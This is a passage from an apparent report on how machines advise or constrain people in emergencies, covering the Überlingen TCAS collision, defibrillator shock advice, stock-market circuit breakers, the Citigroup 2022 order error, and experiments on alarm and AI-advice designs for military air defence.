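| 43 | Controller orders a descent to 35,000 feet | No order from the controller |
| 36 | TCAS orders a climb as the crew begins to descend | TCAS orders a descent, and the captain obeys |
| 29 | Controller repeats the order to descend | Still descending |
| 22 | Still descending | TCAS orders a faster descent |
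| 13 | Still descending | Crew reports a "TCAS descent", but the controller misses it |
| 8 | TCAS orders a faster climb | Still descending |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was ordering a climb. The instructor in the right-hand seat replied, "He is guiding us down!", meaning the controller. The controller then told the crew that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left. The crews probably saw each other's lights, but the BFU found that they could not have judged altitude or flight path well enough at night to avoid the collision by sight.

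The Tupolev operator's manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory, but it also called air traffic control the main means of avoiding collisions and listed the response to "climb" under the heading "Recommendation to the crew". International rules required pilots to use their "best judgement", and German law also referred to recommendations. The Boeing's crew had trained with TCAS in a simulator, while the Tupolev's had not. BFU concluded that a pilot has no better basis for a decision than TCAS and should always follow it, unless complying would be too dangerous.

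Russia disputed part of this account in a statement published with *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*, the appendices to the BFU report. It argued that the Tupolev was already at 35,500 feet and that the controller had reported traffic above it. That argument is weak because the order to climb came when the Tupolev had barely left 36,000 feet. Russia also noted that the Boeing's crew could hear the controller's orders to the Tupolev, which shows how much each crew depended on guessing what the other would do.

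### Why rank has to be settled

The danger came from one crew following TCAS while the other followed the controller. Either source of orders could have prevented the collision if both crews had put it first. According to the Swiss statement in the same appendices, the first TCAS orders would have separated the aircraft safely. If the Boeing had instead ignored TCAS and stayed at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it.

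If 90% of crews follow TCAS when it conflicts with the controller and 10% follow the controller, two crews that meet at random have an 18% chance of following different rules. Not every such pair would collide, but neither crew could rely on the other's next move. An instruction that coordinates people therefore needs a fixed rule, known to all of them, for whether it overrides their other orders.

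There are good reasons to put TCAS above the controller. The controller's display at Zurich updated every 12 seconds and did not yet show the Boeing's descent when he described its position. He also had to learn about the TCAS order by radio, while the two TCAS computers had coordinated their orders directly. IATA and EUROCONTROL's *Performance assessment of pilot compliance to TCAS using FDM* states that crews must follow the resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and should tell the controller as soon as they can. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports EUROCONTROL's position that avoiding a crash into terrain takes priority over following the advisory.

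Engineers also changed TCAS to better handle cases where a crew disobeys its order. In 2002, TCAS could reverse its orders only under certain conditions, such as one aircraft having moved more than 100 feet past the other in altitude. This did not happen because both aircraft were descending together. The next version checks whether each aircraft is following its order and can reverse sooner, so that the obeying crew gets an order that works.

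### The defibrillator

When someone collapses, a bystander usually can't tell whether a shock would help. An AED records the heart's electrical activity through two pads on the chest. Its software looks mainly for ventricular fibrillation, the quivering described earlier, and for some very fast rhythms that a shock can also correct. If it detects either, a voice tells everyone to stand clear and, on most models, the rescuer to press a button. Otherwise it advises against a shock, and the rescuer continues chest compressions. The rescuer can refuse to give a shock but can't give one that the machine has ruled out.

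Under the American Heart Association's 1997 performance goals, an AED should detect more than 90% of cases of clear ventricular fibrillation. It should withhold a shock more than 99% of the time for a normal rhythm and more than 95% of the time for other rhythms that need no shock. The goals are therefore stricter about needless shocks than about missed ones. A shock can disrupt a heart that is beating normally, but if the machine misses a rhythm that needs a shock, it checks again after about two minutes and may catch it then.

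*Use of Automated External Defibrillators by a U.S. Airline* (Page and colleagues, 2000) includes heart recordings for 185 people. The AEDs advised a shock for all 14 with ventricular fibrillation and for nobody else, but 14 cases are too few to establish 100% sensitivity. MacDonald and colleagues (2001) examined about 3,400 analyses by AEDs that ambulance crews had used. They found a sensitivity of 81%, which is below the goal, and a specificity of 99.9%, which means the AEDs almost never advised a needless shock.

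High specificity matters because bystanders attach AEDs to many people who have only fainted. If 76 in 1,000 people need a shock, as in the airline study, and the AED detects 90% of them, it would advise 68 correct shocks and nine needless ones with 99% specificity. With 90% specificity, it would advise 92 needless shocks, more than half of all the shocks it advised.

TCAS designers accept far more false alarms than defibrillator designers do. About two-thirds of the advisories that Michalski and Drozdowski examined were orders to level off, typically given when an aircraft was already about to level off 1,000 feet above or below another, so obeying usually changes the flight very little.

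### When instructions work

The table compares these two machines with the military systems described earlier.

| Condition | TCAS and AEDs | Missile warning | Air defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined threat | Aircraft getting too close, or specific heart rhythms | Incoming missiles are well defined, but the enemy's intentions are not | Clear for ballistic missiles, often unclear for aircraft |
| Few possible actions | Climb, descend or level off; shock or no shock | Wait, protect forces, or launch at various targets | Warn, watch, manoeuvre or fire |
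| Tested error rates | Simulated encounters and recorded heart rhythms | Some data on false alarms, none on real nuclear attacks | Exercises and a few wars |
| Frequent cases | Over 1,000 advisories a year in part of Europe, and many cardiac arrests | No real attack | Few engagements, in varied conditions |
| Mild cost of obeying wrongly | Usually a small change of altitude; a needless shock is worse but rare | Possibly a nuclear war | An airliner or friendly jet lost |
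| No deceptive opponent | Other pilots and patients have no reason to deceive | An enemy may hide or imitate an attack | An attacker may imitate an airliner |

An instruction does not need to meet all of these conditions equally well. A needless shock does more harm than a needless climb, but AEDs make up for this by rarely advising one. An instruction to launch nuclear missiles cannot rely on either low harm or a low error rate, because an error would be catastrophic and nobody can measure how often errors would happen.

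The same warning system can still reasonably tell crews to take steps that are easy to reverse, such as starting the bombers' engines in 1980. A launch order would fail nearly every condition in the table, so the system might reasonably give only evidence about the attack itself.

Air defence also needs separate rules for different targets. An instruction to intercept a ballistic missile is easier to justify than one to fire at an aircraft, because an aircraft's path may fit either an airliner or an attacker. Patriot's false track in 2003 shows that an instruction to intercept a missile can also be wrong.

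Having many cases to learn from helps engineers more than individual users, who each see few of them. The European data contain about one resolution advisory for every 7,200 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would see one about every nine years. Airlines can make up for this with simulator training because they know what real encounters look like. Missile-warning crews can also train in simulators, but the simulators' designers have to guess what a real attack would look like.

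Even a large record of past cases is less useful when an opponent is trying to deceive the machine. TCAS can order a climb or descent only if the other aircraft reports its altitude. This works well because airline pilots want other aircraft to detect them. An attacker can switch off its transponder, send a false identity or copy an airliner's route. It may also change tactics once it learns what the defender's machine looks for, so a test on thousands of past tracks can't establish the machine's error rate against such an attacker.

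## Forcing a pause: trading circuit breakers and order blocks

A stock exchange's circuit breaker stops all trading once prices have fallen by a set amount. The halt comes without an explanation or advice, and traders use the time to work out for themselves why prices fell and whether to buy or sell. Banks do something similar on a smaller scale, with software that blocks any order above a limit.

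### The American rule

The market-wide rule in the United States depends on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies. Every second, a computer compares the latest value of the index with the previous day's close.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Length of the halt |
|---|---|
| 7% | 15 minutes |
| 13% | 15 minutes |
| 20% | Rest of the day |

Each of the 15-minute halts can happen only once a day, and only before 3:25 p.m., 35 minutes before the market closes. NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) explains that the halts are for falls severe enough to exhaust liquidity, so that sellers can hardly find buyers. Most exchanges keep accepting orders during a halt. They then hold an auction that sets a single reopening price from the waiting orders, so the halt also produces evidence of what people are willing to pay.

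The rule goes back to 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index of 30 leading companies fell 22.6% in a day. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by American exchanges with advisers from trading firms, describes how the thresholds changed afterwards. The first version, in 1988, stopped trading for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points, then about 12%. As the market rose, a fixed number of points became a smaller percentage fall. By 27 October 1997, the first threshold had been raised to 350 points, but that equalled a fall of only 4.5%. Trading stopped for half an hour that day, and after it resumed the Dow fell another 200 points in 24 minutes, which closed the market for the day. Officials at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, decided that the thresholds were far too low, and in 1998 the exchanges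 raised them to 10%, 20% and 30%.

Those thresholds turned out to be too high. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow dropped about 9% in 13 minutes and recovered within minutes, without reaching a 10% drop. Some shares traded for one penny. At about the time the fall ended, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading in the main S&P 500 futures contract for five seconds. The timing suggests that even a short pause can help when prices fall for lack of buyers rather than because of bad news, though one case can't prove it. The exchanges adopted the present thresholds in 2012.

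The Flash Crash also led to price bands for single stocks, which prevent trades too far above or below a stock's average price over the previous five minutes. According to Fidelity, the limit for one class of stocks priced above $3 is 10% either way, and it generally doubles in the last 25 minutes of the trading day. If a stock stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in it pauses for five minutes. A band interferes less than a halt because people can still trade at prices within it.

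*How Effective are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2017) examines the single-stock pauses that exchanges introduced after the Flash Crash. The pauses tended to break short price trends and helped prices reflect new information, but they did not calm the market afterwards. A pause may therefore help people gather information even if it does not calm them.

### Four halts in March 2020

After 1997, nothing triggered the market-wide rule until the Covid-19 pandemic, when the S&P 500 reached the 7% threshold on four days in ten.

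| Date in 2020 | Halt began | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m., one second after opening | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The index fell further after every halt, and on three of the four days it closed below the level that had triggered the halt. The purpose of the halts is to keep the market working, and a pandemic was a good reason for prices to fall, so these declines don't mean the halts failed.

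The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Price quotes became steadier after trading resumed, and every S&P 500 stock was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, from the World Federation of Exchanges, similarly reports that selling pressure eased after the halts and prices became more informative, although the firms that usually stand ready to buy and sell were more reluctant to do so than after single-stock pauses.

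Exchanges or their trade body produced both studies, and both rely mainly on comparing the market before and after a halt. Three of the halts began within six minutes of the opening, often the most volatile part of the day. Prices might have settled over the next half hour without a halt.

In *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, Li and Yao (2023) measured how much conditions changed around trading halts and subtracted the change in a comparison group without a halt, a method called difference-in-differences. They found that immediately after reopening, prices became more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. But trading volume rose, and people bought more of the stocks that had fallen hardest. Li and Yao conclude that the halts helped to stabilise the market after making conditions worse at first. Since a market-wide halt stops every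 American stock at once, the comparison group has to come from other times or other markets, which may differ in other ways.

Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, doubts that the halts were needed. In an interview with Vereckey for *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, he said he saw no obvious signs that the market was malfunctioning as the index approached the threshold. If he is right, the halts were false alarms that did little harm.

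### The magnet effect

People may rush to trade when they expect a halt. Suppose a fund has to raise cash by noon. Without a circuit breaker, it could wait for a better price. If it expects a halt that would last past noon, it has to sell now, and its selling brings the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models the effect mathematically. Investors can't sell during a halt and are stuck with the risk they hold, so they want to hold less as a halt becomes likely. The price then has to fall further to attract buyers for their shares. In the model, the circuit breaker makes prices more volatile near the threshold and more likely to reach it.

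Chen and his co-authors then examined trading in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. As the market approached a threshold, volatility rose at an accelerating rate, sharp falls became more likely and trading increased, as the model predicts. With years of data, they did not have to rely on a handful of halts. But a market that has already fallen 6% usually has other reasons to be volatile, so it is hard to tell how much of the pattern the threshold causes.

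The MWCB Working Group rejected the magnet effect for the 7% and 13% thresholds. On 11 March 2020 the index fell 6.1% and then turned back, and on the four days with halts it kept falling past 7% but never reached 13%. The group concluded from this that the thresholds did not determine where prices settled. That argument is rather weak, because the magnet effect concerns how fast traders sell before a halt, and a further fall afterwards is little evidence about that. On 16 March traders had only one second to sell before the halt. The effect had much time to appear only on 18 March, when the market slid for about two hours.

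The World Federation of Exchanges has more direct evidence, since it found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts. It studied smaller members of the S&P 500 and companies just outside the index, while Chen and his colleagues studied futures, so both could be right about the trades they examined.

China's experience is the best-known case for the magnet effect. From January 2016, a 5% fall in its main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The market reached both thresholds on 4 January, the rule's first day, and again on 7 January, when it closed within half an hour of opening. Regulators then suspended the rule. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed price adjustment. The thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so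 after the first halt traders knew that the second was close and would last the rest of the day. SEC officials had suspected the same problem in 1997.

Price limits on individual stocks may add to the pull. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examines a small group of stocks that hit their price ceilings during a market collapse. By one measure, the ceilings attracted prices six times as strongly when the market index was within 3% of triggering a halt.

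Two changes might weaken the effect. Chen told Vereckey that thresholds should be wider in markets that are normally more volatile, and that regulators should look for direct evidence of disorder as well as falling prices. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* shows in theory that a halt triggered by volatility attracts prices less than one triggered by a price level. The MWCB Working Group, however, values a simple, certain rule, because traders learned to handle the halts after going through several. If signs of disorder triggered the halt, traders would find it harder to trade ahead of it, but they would also find it harder to prepare.

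### South Korea in 2026

South Korea has recently provided many more cases. Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026) explains that trading stops for 20 minutes when the country's main index, the KOSPI, falls 8%, and again at 15%, and that a 20% fall closes the market for the day. The Financial News (2026) counted 13 halts from 2000 to mid-July 2026, seven of them in 2026. Four came in July, a record according to Fortune (2026). The Korea Herald's *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) reports that the tenth halt of the year began at 9:03 a.m. on 6 November, after American technology shares fell.

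Market outcomes after trading halts varied a lot. MoneyWeek's *Stock market circuit breaker* (2026) describes 4 March, when Korean shares fell 12% despite a halt. The Financial News' *KOSPI Falls 6% but Trims Losses After Circuit Breaker* (2026) reports that five days later, trading stopped at about 10:31 a.m., and by 2:30 p.m. the KOSPI's loss had narrowed to 6.5%. Judged by only one of these days, halts could look useless or highly effective.

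Korea also has a milder measure called a sidecar. If KOSPI 200 futures move 5% and stay there for a minute, the exchange suspends computer-driven "program" orders in that direction for five minutes. *Do Korea's sidecars still work?* (Im, 2026) counted 49 sidecars on the main market by late September, compared with 26 in all of 2008. On 23 November, *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported a sidecar for the second trading day in a row.

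*Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (Lee, 2026) quotes critics who argue that investors rush to sell before a sidecar starts, and that orders build up during it and surge afterwards. On 28 and 29 July, the market kept falling after a sidecar until the full circuit breaker halted trading. Others reply that share prices had risen too far and had to fall. The United States dropped its sidecars in 1999 because they could interfere with setting prices. In Hong Kong, a sudden move in a major stock limits trading to a price band for five minutes, so people can reconsider while the market stays open.

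Alarm fatigue can lead hospital staff to ignore an alarm, which then has no effect. A sidecar stops program orders even if traders ignore it, but frequent use makes it a weaker signal that something unusual is happening.

### 711 warnings in one box

A mistake at Citigroup on 2 May 2022 lets readers compare warnings, confirmation requests and blocks within a single event. The Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the bank's British regulators, fined Citigroup's London-based trading company £33.9 million, and its *Final Notice* (2024) reconstructs the event almost minute by minute.

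A trader who wanted to sell $58 million of European shares typed 58 million into the order screen's field for the number of units of a share index, instead of the field for the value in dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks in 13 countries.

The trader did check the total. But a price feed was down, and the software replaced the missing price with −1, so the field the trader looked at showed minus 58 million. The trader saw the expected number and clicked "Execute". Other fields on the same screen showed the correct value.

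A box then appeared with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The full list included 65 hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The other 646 were soft blocks, which require only confirmation, and the trader overrode them all without reading them. One soft block was supposed to appear when a whole order exceeded $100 million. It was at the bottom of the list, and because of the missing price it showed only that the software could not calculate the total.

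| Control | What it required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Warning: 284 alerts about orders above $25 million each | Monitoring staff had to notice and act | The person covering for absent colleagues did not pass them on |
| Confirmation request: 646 soft blocks | The trader had to approve | The trader overrode them together |
| Hard block: 65 single stocks | Nothing | The blocks stopped $248 billion |
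| Suspension: 242 of the other 284 orders | Staff had to approve any restart | The suspensions halted orders worth $163 billion, most of them partly filled |

The bank's trading software sells large orders in small pieces, which limited the damage. At 9:07 a.m. the trader opened a separate risk screen, saw a large and growing bet against European shares, and realised something was wrong. By the time the trader cancelled the order, about 15 minutes after entering it, the bank had sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times the intended amount. Meanwhile, monitoring staff were searching news services to find out why European prices were moving. Another monitoring team emailed a warning 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order.

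The blocks worked better than the warnings that day, but the confirmation box was unusually bad. A single message reading "This order is for $444 billion" might well have stopped the trader. The case is therefore stronger evidence against hiding a confirmation request among hundreds of others than against asking for confirmation.

The blocks also had gaps. The London desk had no hard limit on the total value of an order, although its New York counterpart had used one for about nine years. The regulator concluded that such a limit would have prevented the error. To work, the limit would have had to block any order whose total it couldn't calculate, because missing data had disabled the soft limit.

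Hard limits also offer less protection when people can change them without review or approval. In the turmoil of March 2020, Citigroup staff had raised the limit on how far a stock's price could move before sales stopped from 5% to 15%, and nobody reviewed the limit again until after the error. In another of the bank's systems, traders changed a maximum order value 985 times in about a year without the required approval.

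### What a pause needs

For a forced pause to work, somebody must have authority over everyone whose actions matter. American exchanges can stop trading in more than 9,000 securities at once, but in March 2020 futures kept trading for about a minute after each halt, because CME staff heard about the halts on a conference call and stopped futures by hand. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in those minutes. Korea's sidecars leave a larger gap, because individual investors can keep selling.

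The activity also needs a safe state to stop in. When trading stops, people keep the shares and cash they have. In the simulated market of *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), one control halted any AI trading agent that had lost 3% of a full position, but left its shares unsold because forced sales could have deepened the fall. In one test, the true value of a stock dropped 8%. Without controls, 400 agents drove the price about 10% below the new value. With this limit and a second, faster control, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value. However, the faster control also caused false alarms, halting agents based on Google's Gemini models 2.4 times an hour even when the market was calm.

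Stopping only part of an action can be less safe than completing it or stopping it entirely. In 2018 a Citigroup client wanted to move 3.5 million shares between banks, which meant buying and selling the same number at the same closing price. The exchange rejected both orders as too large, which did no harm. But staff noticed only the rejected purchase, split it into smaller orders and bought two million shares without selling any, which lost the bank $2.7 million.

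Finally, people must be able to undo or make up for the harm a delay causes. Sellers who wait 15 minutes may get a lower price, but most can still sell. Options exchanges also cancelled about 5,000 trades that went through after the halts in March 2020. A defibrillator could not force a similar pause during a cardiac arrest, because every minute without treatment harms the patient.

### Which military steps could wait

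An incoming missile meets none of these conditions. The defender has no authority over it, it has no safe state, and the harm when it lands is permanent. A 15-minute halt would also last about as long as a missile's flight from a submarine near the coast.

A defender can still pause its own response. Intercepting a missile can't wait, and easily reversed steps such as starting bomber engines shouldn't wait either. A strike on a building can usually wait, and so can a nuclear response if enough forces and leaders would survive the attack.

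In 2003, Patriot batteries were still in automatic mode when an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", and an interceptor fired and killed an American pilot. A lock of a few seconds would have given the officer a chance to notice the mode. But those seconds might matter against a real ballistic missile, so the lock would make more sense when other radars showed no missile.

A market halt stops buyers and sellers together, but a country that locks its own weapons leaves its opponent free to act. A forced military pause therefore suits only steps that a country could safely delay even if its opponent does not, unless both sides agree to pause and each can check that the other has done so.

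Locking strike orders once a crisis passed a certain level could also produce something like the magnet effect, because a commander who saw the level approaching might order strikes early. A fixed delay before every strike on a building, in calm and crisis alike, would remove that incentive. The delay would need exceptions, for example when the building houses a launcher that is about to fire. If the officer who ordered the strike could also grant the exception, the delay would be only a soft block, and an officer in a hurry might click through it as the Citigroup trader did.

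## Forms of advice between evidence and recommendation

A forced pause gives people time to think but doesn't otherwise help them. Designers have tried other ways to help without making the decision for them. A machine can show how likely a threat is, withhold its advice until the person has made a judgement, present the evidence for each possible explanation, or start helping before the emergency begins. These designs differ greatly in how much time they need.

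### Alarms with more than two levels

An ordinary alarm is either on or off. In 1988 Sorkin and two colleagues proposed a "likelihood alarm", which also shows how probable the problem is, for example amber for "possible" and red for "likely". Reading a colour takes hardly any time, so this design suits emergencies better than most.

Bustamante and Bliss (2005), in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, found that people who are told how likely an alarm is to be true may answer fewer alarms overall but are better at picking out the true ones, especially when busy. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found no such benefit for cockpit warnings about nearby aircraft, although those warnings were graded by the distance between aircraft rather than the likelihood of a collision.

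*Do we really need more stages?* (Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, 2020) compared four alarm systems in a simulated chemical plant. A new container arrived every six seconds, and volunteers had to decide whether to repair it while doing sums to order supplies. About 30% of the containers were faulty.

| Alarm system | How often each signal was right |
|---|---|
| Sensitive on-off alarm | 43% |
| Two grades of alert | Red 88%, yellow 29% |
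| Three grades of alert | Red 88%, amber 50%, yellow 18% |
| Cautious on-off alarm | 69% |

Volunteers with the cautious alarm were the best at telling faulty containers from sound ones, and those with the three-grade alarm did better than those with the sensitive alarm. The cautious-alarm group also missed the fewest faults because they obeyed the alarm almost every time, even though it missed more faults than the other alarms. Most volunteers with the three-grade alarm ignored yellow, and half of them treated amber like red, so in practice they used it as an on-off alarm.

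The scoring helps to explain this, because both kinds of mistake lost two points and a repair was therefore worthwhile only if a fault was more than 50% likely. On average, a fault was more likely than that when the cautious alarm signalled and less likely when the sensitive one did. The experiment therefore supports setting an alarm's cut-off to suit the decision, rather than always preferring fewer alarms. In the earlier warship example, the threshold for acting was only 9%, so an alarm this cautious could stay silent for too long.

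Each extra grade of alarm also needs its own response. NORAD's statements of confidence were a kind of graded alarm, but the conference rules treated "medium" and "high" alike, even though the officers had taken care to distinguish them.

### Advice after a first judgement

An AI advisor can withhold its advice until the person has given an answer, which forces the person to look at the evidence first. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, interviewed an airline pilot who compared this to good practice in the cockpit. If the captain names an airport, the first officer tends to agree, so the captain should let the first officer speak first.

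*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier research and reports that people are less likely to follow wrong advice if they make their own judgment before seeing it. But radiologists who judged an X-ray first also made less use of good advice, even when the AI was more accurate than they were. People who see the advice first decide faster and feel more confident.

In Rieger and Manzey's luggage-screening experiment, people who received advice in this order did no worse with 4.5 seconds per image than with 9, but their task was simple. An officer on a warship would have to judge an aircraft, read the advice and settle any disagreement. The crew of the Vincennes had 20 to 30 seconds between the first false altitude report and the decision to fire, which would barely have been enough time for all three steps.

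The AI could prompt for the first judgement earlier, since the captain of the Vincennes had known about the aircraft for about three minutes by then. It could also save time by advising only when its assessment differed from that judgement, but the crew might then take silence for agreement even if the AI had no useful data. Another variant makes everyone wait 30 seconds for the AI's answer. That is half the time the Patriot crew had before it shot down the Tornado, according to the British estimate.

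### Evidence for and against, with no verdict

The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a design he calls "evaluative AI" (Miller, 2023, *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*). The machine filters out unlikely explanations and gives evidence for and against any others the person wants to explore, without having to pick the right one. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) gives the example of a mark on a patient's skin. The system might list melanoma, a second type of skin cancer and a patch of sun damage, with evidence for and against each. For the aircraft in the strait, it might list a steady climb as evidence for an airliner and the missing identification reply as evidence for a fighter.

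Le and colleagues tested the idea with 302 people, who judged whether 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. A computer model calculated how strongly features such as age and location counted for or against each price, using the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The researchers chose houses so that the model's prediction was wrong for half of them.

| What people saw | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right |
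|---|---|---|
| The prediction and the evidence for it | 74% | 18% |
| The same evidence, with the prediction hidden | 54% | 41% |
| Evidence for all three prices, with no prediction | 53% | 24% |

People who saw evidence for all three prices also gave the best probability estimates and took no longer than the others. Those who saw evidence without knowing which price it supported often ignored it.

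Testing with a model that is wrong half the time makes recommendations look worse than they would with a more accurate model. By the break-even formula given earlier, showing the prediction would lead to more correct answers if the model were right more than about three-quarters of the time. The true threshold is probably lower, because some people who rejected a wrong prediction must have chosen another wrong price.

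That may explain why a second test found no benefit. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, asked 375 people to estimate how likely each of four individuals was to earn more than the median income, based on 20 facts about each. The AI was right in about 75% of cases. Accuracy did not differ significantly between people given a recommendation, evidence, both or neither. People given only evidence took 52 to 56 seconds per decision, compared with 41 for those given only a recommendation. When people had to click to see the evidence, only 63% opened both sides every time.

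Neither experiment set a time limit. The closest test under realistic pressure is the Navy's TADMUS programme, where officers found a similar list most helpful when they had time to spare.

Evidence without a recommendation can also mislead. For one house whose correct price was high, the model's evidence favoured a medium price and counted strongly against a high one. All the participants chose medium, according to Le and colleagues. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes having several models with different sources debate each hypothesis. This might expose such an error if the models don't all share it, but it would give the user more to read.

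### Evidence beside a verdict

Many AI systems now give an answer and the documents behind it. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Show me the evidence*, with 208 people who used an AI to check eight factual claims. The AI showed everyone its verdict and how certain it was, and they could open two documents it had used. Some also saw a written explanation of either the verdict or the AI's uncertainty. Participants had five minutes per claim to choose between using the verdict and doing more research.

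People accepted 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, and the explanations made no significant difference. They said they had used the documents in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source. But explanations reduced checking. About 56% of people who had one opened every document, compared with 83% of those who didn't. Since everyone could open the documents, the experiment can't show how much better people did with them than they would have with a verdict alone.

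Placing the documents on the same screen seems to have helped. In earlier studies, people opened links to outside sources only 10% to 28% of the time. Warren and colleagues added the five-minute limit after trial runs in which people concentrated on the documents and paid little attention to the AI. In an emergency, though, five minutes is often too long, and doing more research may not be possible.

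*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a more convincing explanation leads to better decisions. In the study, 320 people predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Some saw only an AI's prediction, and others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. None of the explanations made people significantly more accurate.

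People given a neutral explanation followed the AI more often than people given only the prediction. Much of the extra reliance on explained predictions came when the AI was wrong. Extremely persuasive explanations also slowed people down. Timing started after the explanation had finished appearing word by word, so the real delay was longer than measured. Participants had no time limit, but an officer with one minute would probably gain more from a pointer to the relevant reading than from a paragraph defending the AI's verdict.

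### Support before the emergency

Zhang and colleagues tested a way for pilots to do some of the work of choosing an airport before an emergency. In three simulated flights that could not reach their destinations, 32 airline pilots had to choose where to land. All of them had a table showing the weather and runway conditions at nearby airports and how much fuel would remain on arrival. Eight pilots had only this table, and another eight also received up to three recommended airports once the problem began. A third group of eight used a "continuous" version that highlighted possible problems at airports throughout the flight but never recommended one. The last eight had highlights during normal flight and recommendations in the emergency.

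When a passenger had a heart attack over the sea, pilots with the combined version decided 82 seconds sooner on average than those with recommendations alone. Many pilots with the combined version had already picked Casablanca in case something urgent happened, so they only needed the recommendation to confirm their plan. Pilots who hadn't picked an airport in advance had to check the recommendation first. With such small groups, the difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

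Preparation helped less in the other two flights. An engine failure took several minutes to handle, and by then the aircraft had moved, so the pilots had to get their bearings again. When Hamburg airport closed, the pilots needed a convenient airport near their destination, but they had prepared for an urgent landing.

The Hamburg flight also tested whether pilots relied too much on the system, which recommended Hanover but didn't account for the many other aircraft that would divert there. Only one of the eight pilots with the plain table chose Hanover without thinking about traffic. Six did so with recommendations, four with continuous support and three with the combined version. Only the increase from one to six was statistically significant, so continuous support may reduce this error compared with recommendations, but the experiment can't confirm it.

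This kind of support depends on having data to monitor before the emergency. It could suit a warship that has tracked an aircraft for several minutes or a ward where a patient is slowly getting worse, but it can't do much for a bystander whose neighbour suddenly collapses.

The table compares how much time these designs need.

| Design | Strictest time limit in these tests | Extra time for the user |
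|---|---|---|
| Graded alarm | 6 seconds per decision | Almost none |
| Advice after a first judgement | 4.5 seconds to inspect an image | Making a judgement, then settling any disagreement |
| Evidence for and against | None | None for Le and colleagues; 11 to 15 seconds for Kornowicz |
| Documents beside a verdict | 5 minutes per claim | Reading time |
| Written explanation | None for Marusich and colleagues | Reading time, and longer decisions if highly persuasive |
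| Continuous support | None, though one flight was very urgent | Attention before the emergency |

An officer with less than a minute to decide could use a graded alarm and perhaps a plan made earlier. Reading the evidence for several hypotheses would usually take too long, unless a colleague did it.

### Recommending only restraint

A designer can also vary the form of advice according to the action, which could be called asymmetric advice. The machine might recommend steps that are easy to undo or that call for restraint, such as "hold fire and query again", but give only evidence about irreversible steps, such as firing.

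The argument for recommending only further checks is that their action threshold is low. An unnecessary radio call does almost no harm, so the machine can recommend one on the basis of a rough probability. A recommendation to launch nuclear missiles needs near-certainty, but the probability depends heavily on a base rate that is largely guesswork. Automation bias also does less harm if the only advice people can follow blindly is to check again. The crew of the Vincennes would have needed a few seconds to follow a prompt to read the altitude on the screen.

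One weakness is that the absence of advice also conveys information. Suppose one in ten approaching aircraft is an attacker, and the machine advises holding fire for 95% of harmless aircraft and 20% of attackers. It then gives no advice for 5% of harmless aircraft and 80% of attackers, so when no advice appears, the probability of an attack rises from 10% to 64%. An officer who knows the system may take the blank screen as permission to fire. Similarly, some pilots in Zhang and colleagues' study felt reassured because the airport they preferred had no highlights.

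The designer could avoid this by making the advice depend only on the time left. "Query again" would appear whenever there was time for another query, whatever the machine's estimate of the threat. When it disappeared, the officer could infer only that time had run out.

Waiting can also be irreversible. If a missile is 20 seconds from the ship, holding fire for 20 seconds is as final as firing. With a threshold as low as the warship's, a machine that could only recommend restraint would often give no advice or the wrong advice when it mattered most. People also can't always tell which steps they can undo, as the order to bring Patriot launchers to "ready" showed.

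An opponent who knows that the machine favours waiting can exploit this. An attacker might send an airliner's code and answer each query with a plausible excuse. At 600 knots, three delays of 20 seconds would bring the attacker 10 nautical miles closer. The designer could limit the number of queries or have the machine stop advising restraint inside a certain distance, but an attacker who learned either limit could plan around it.

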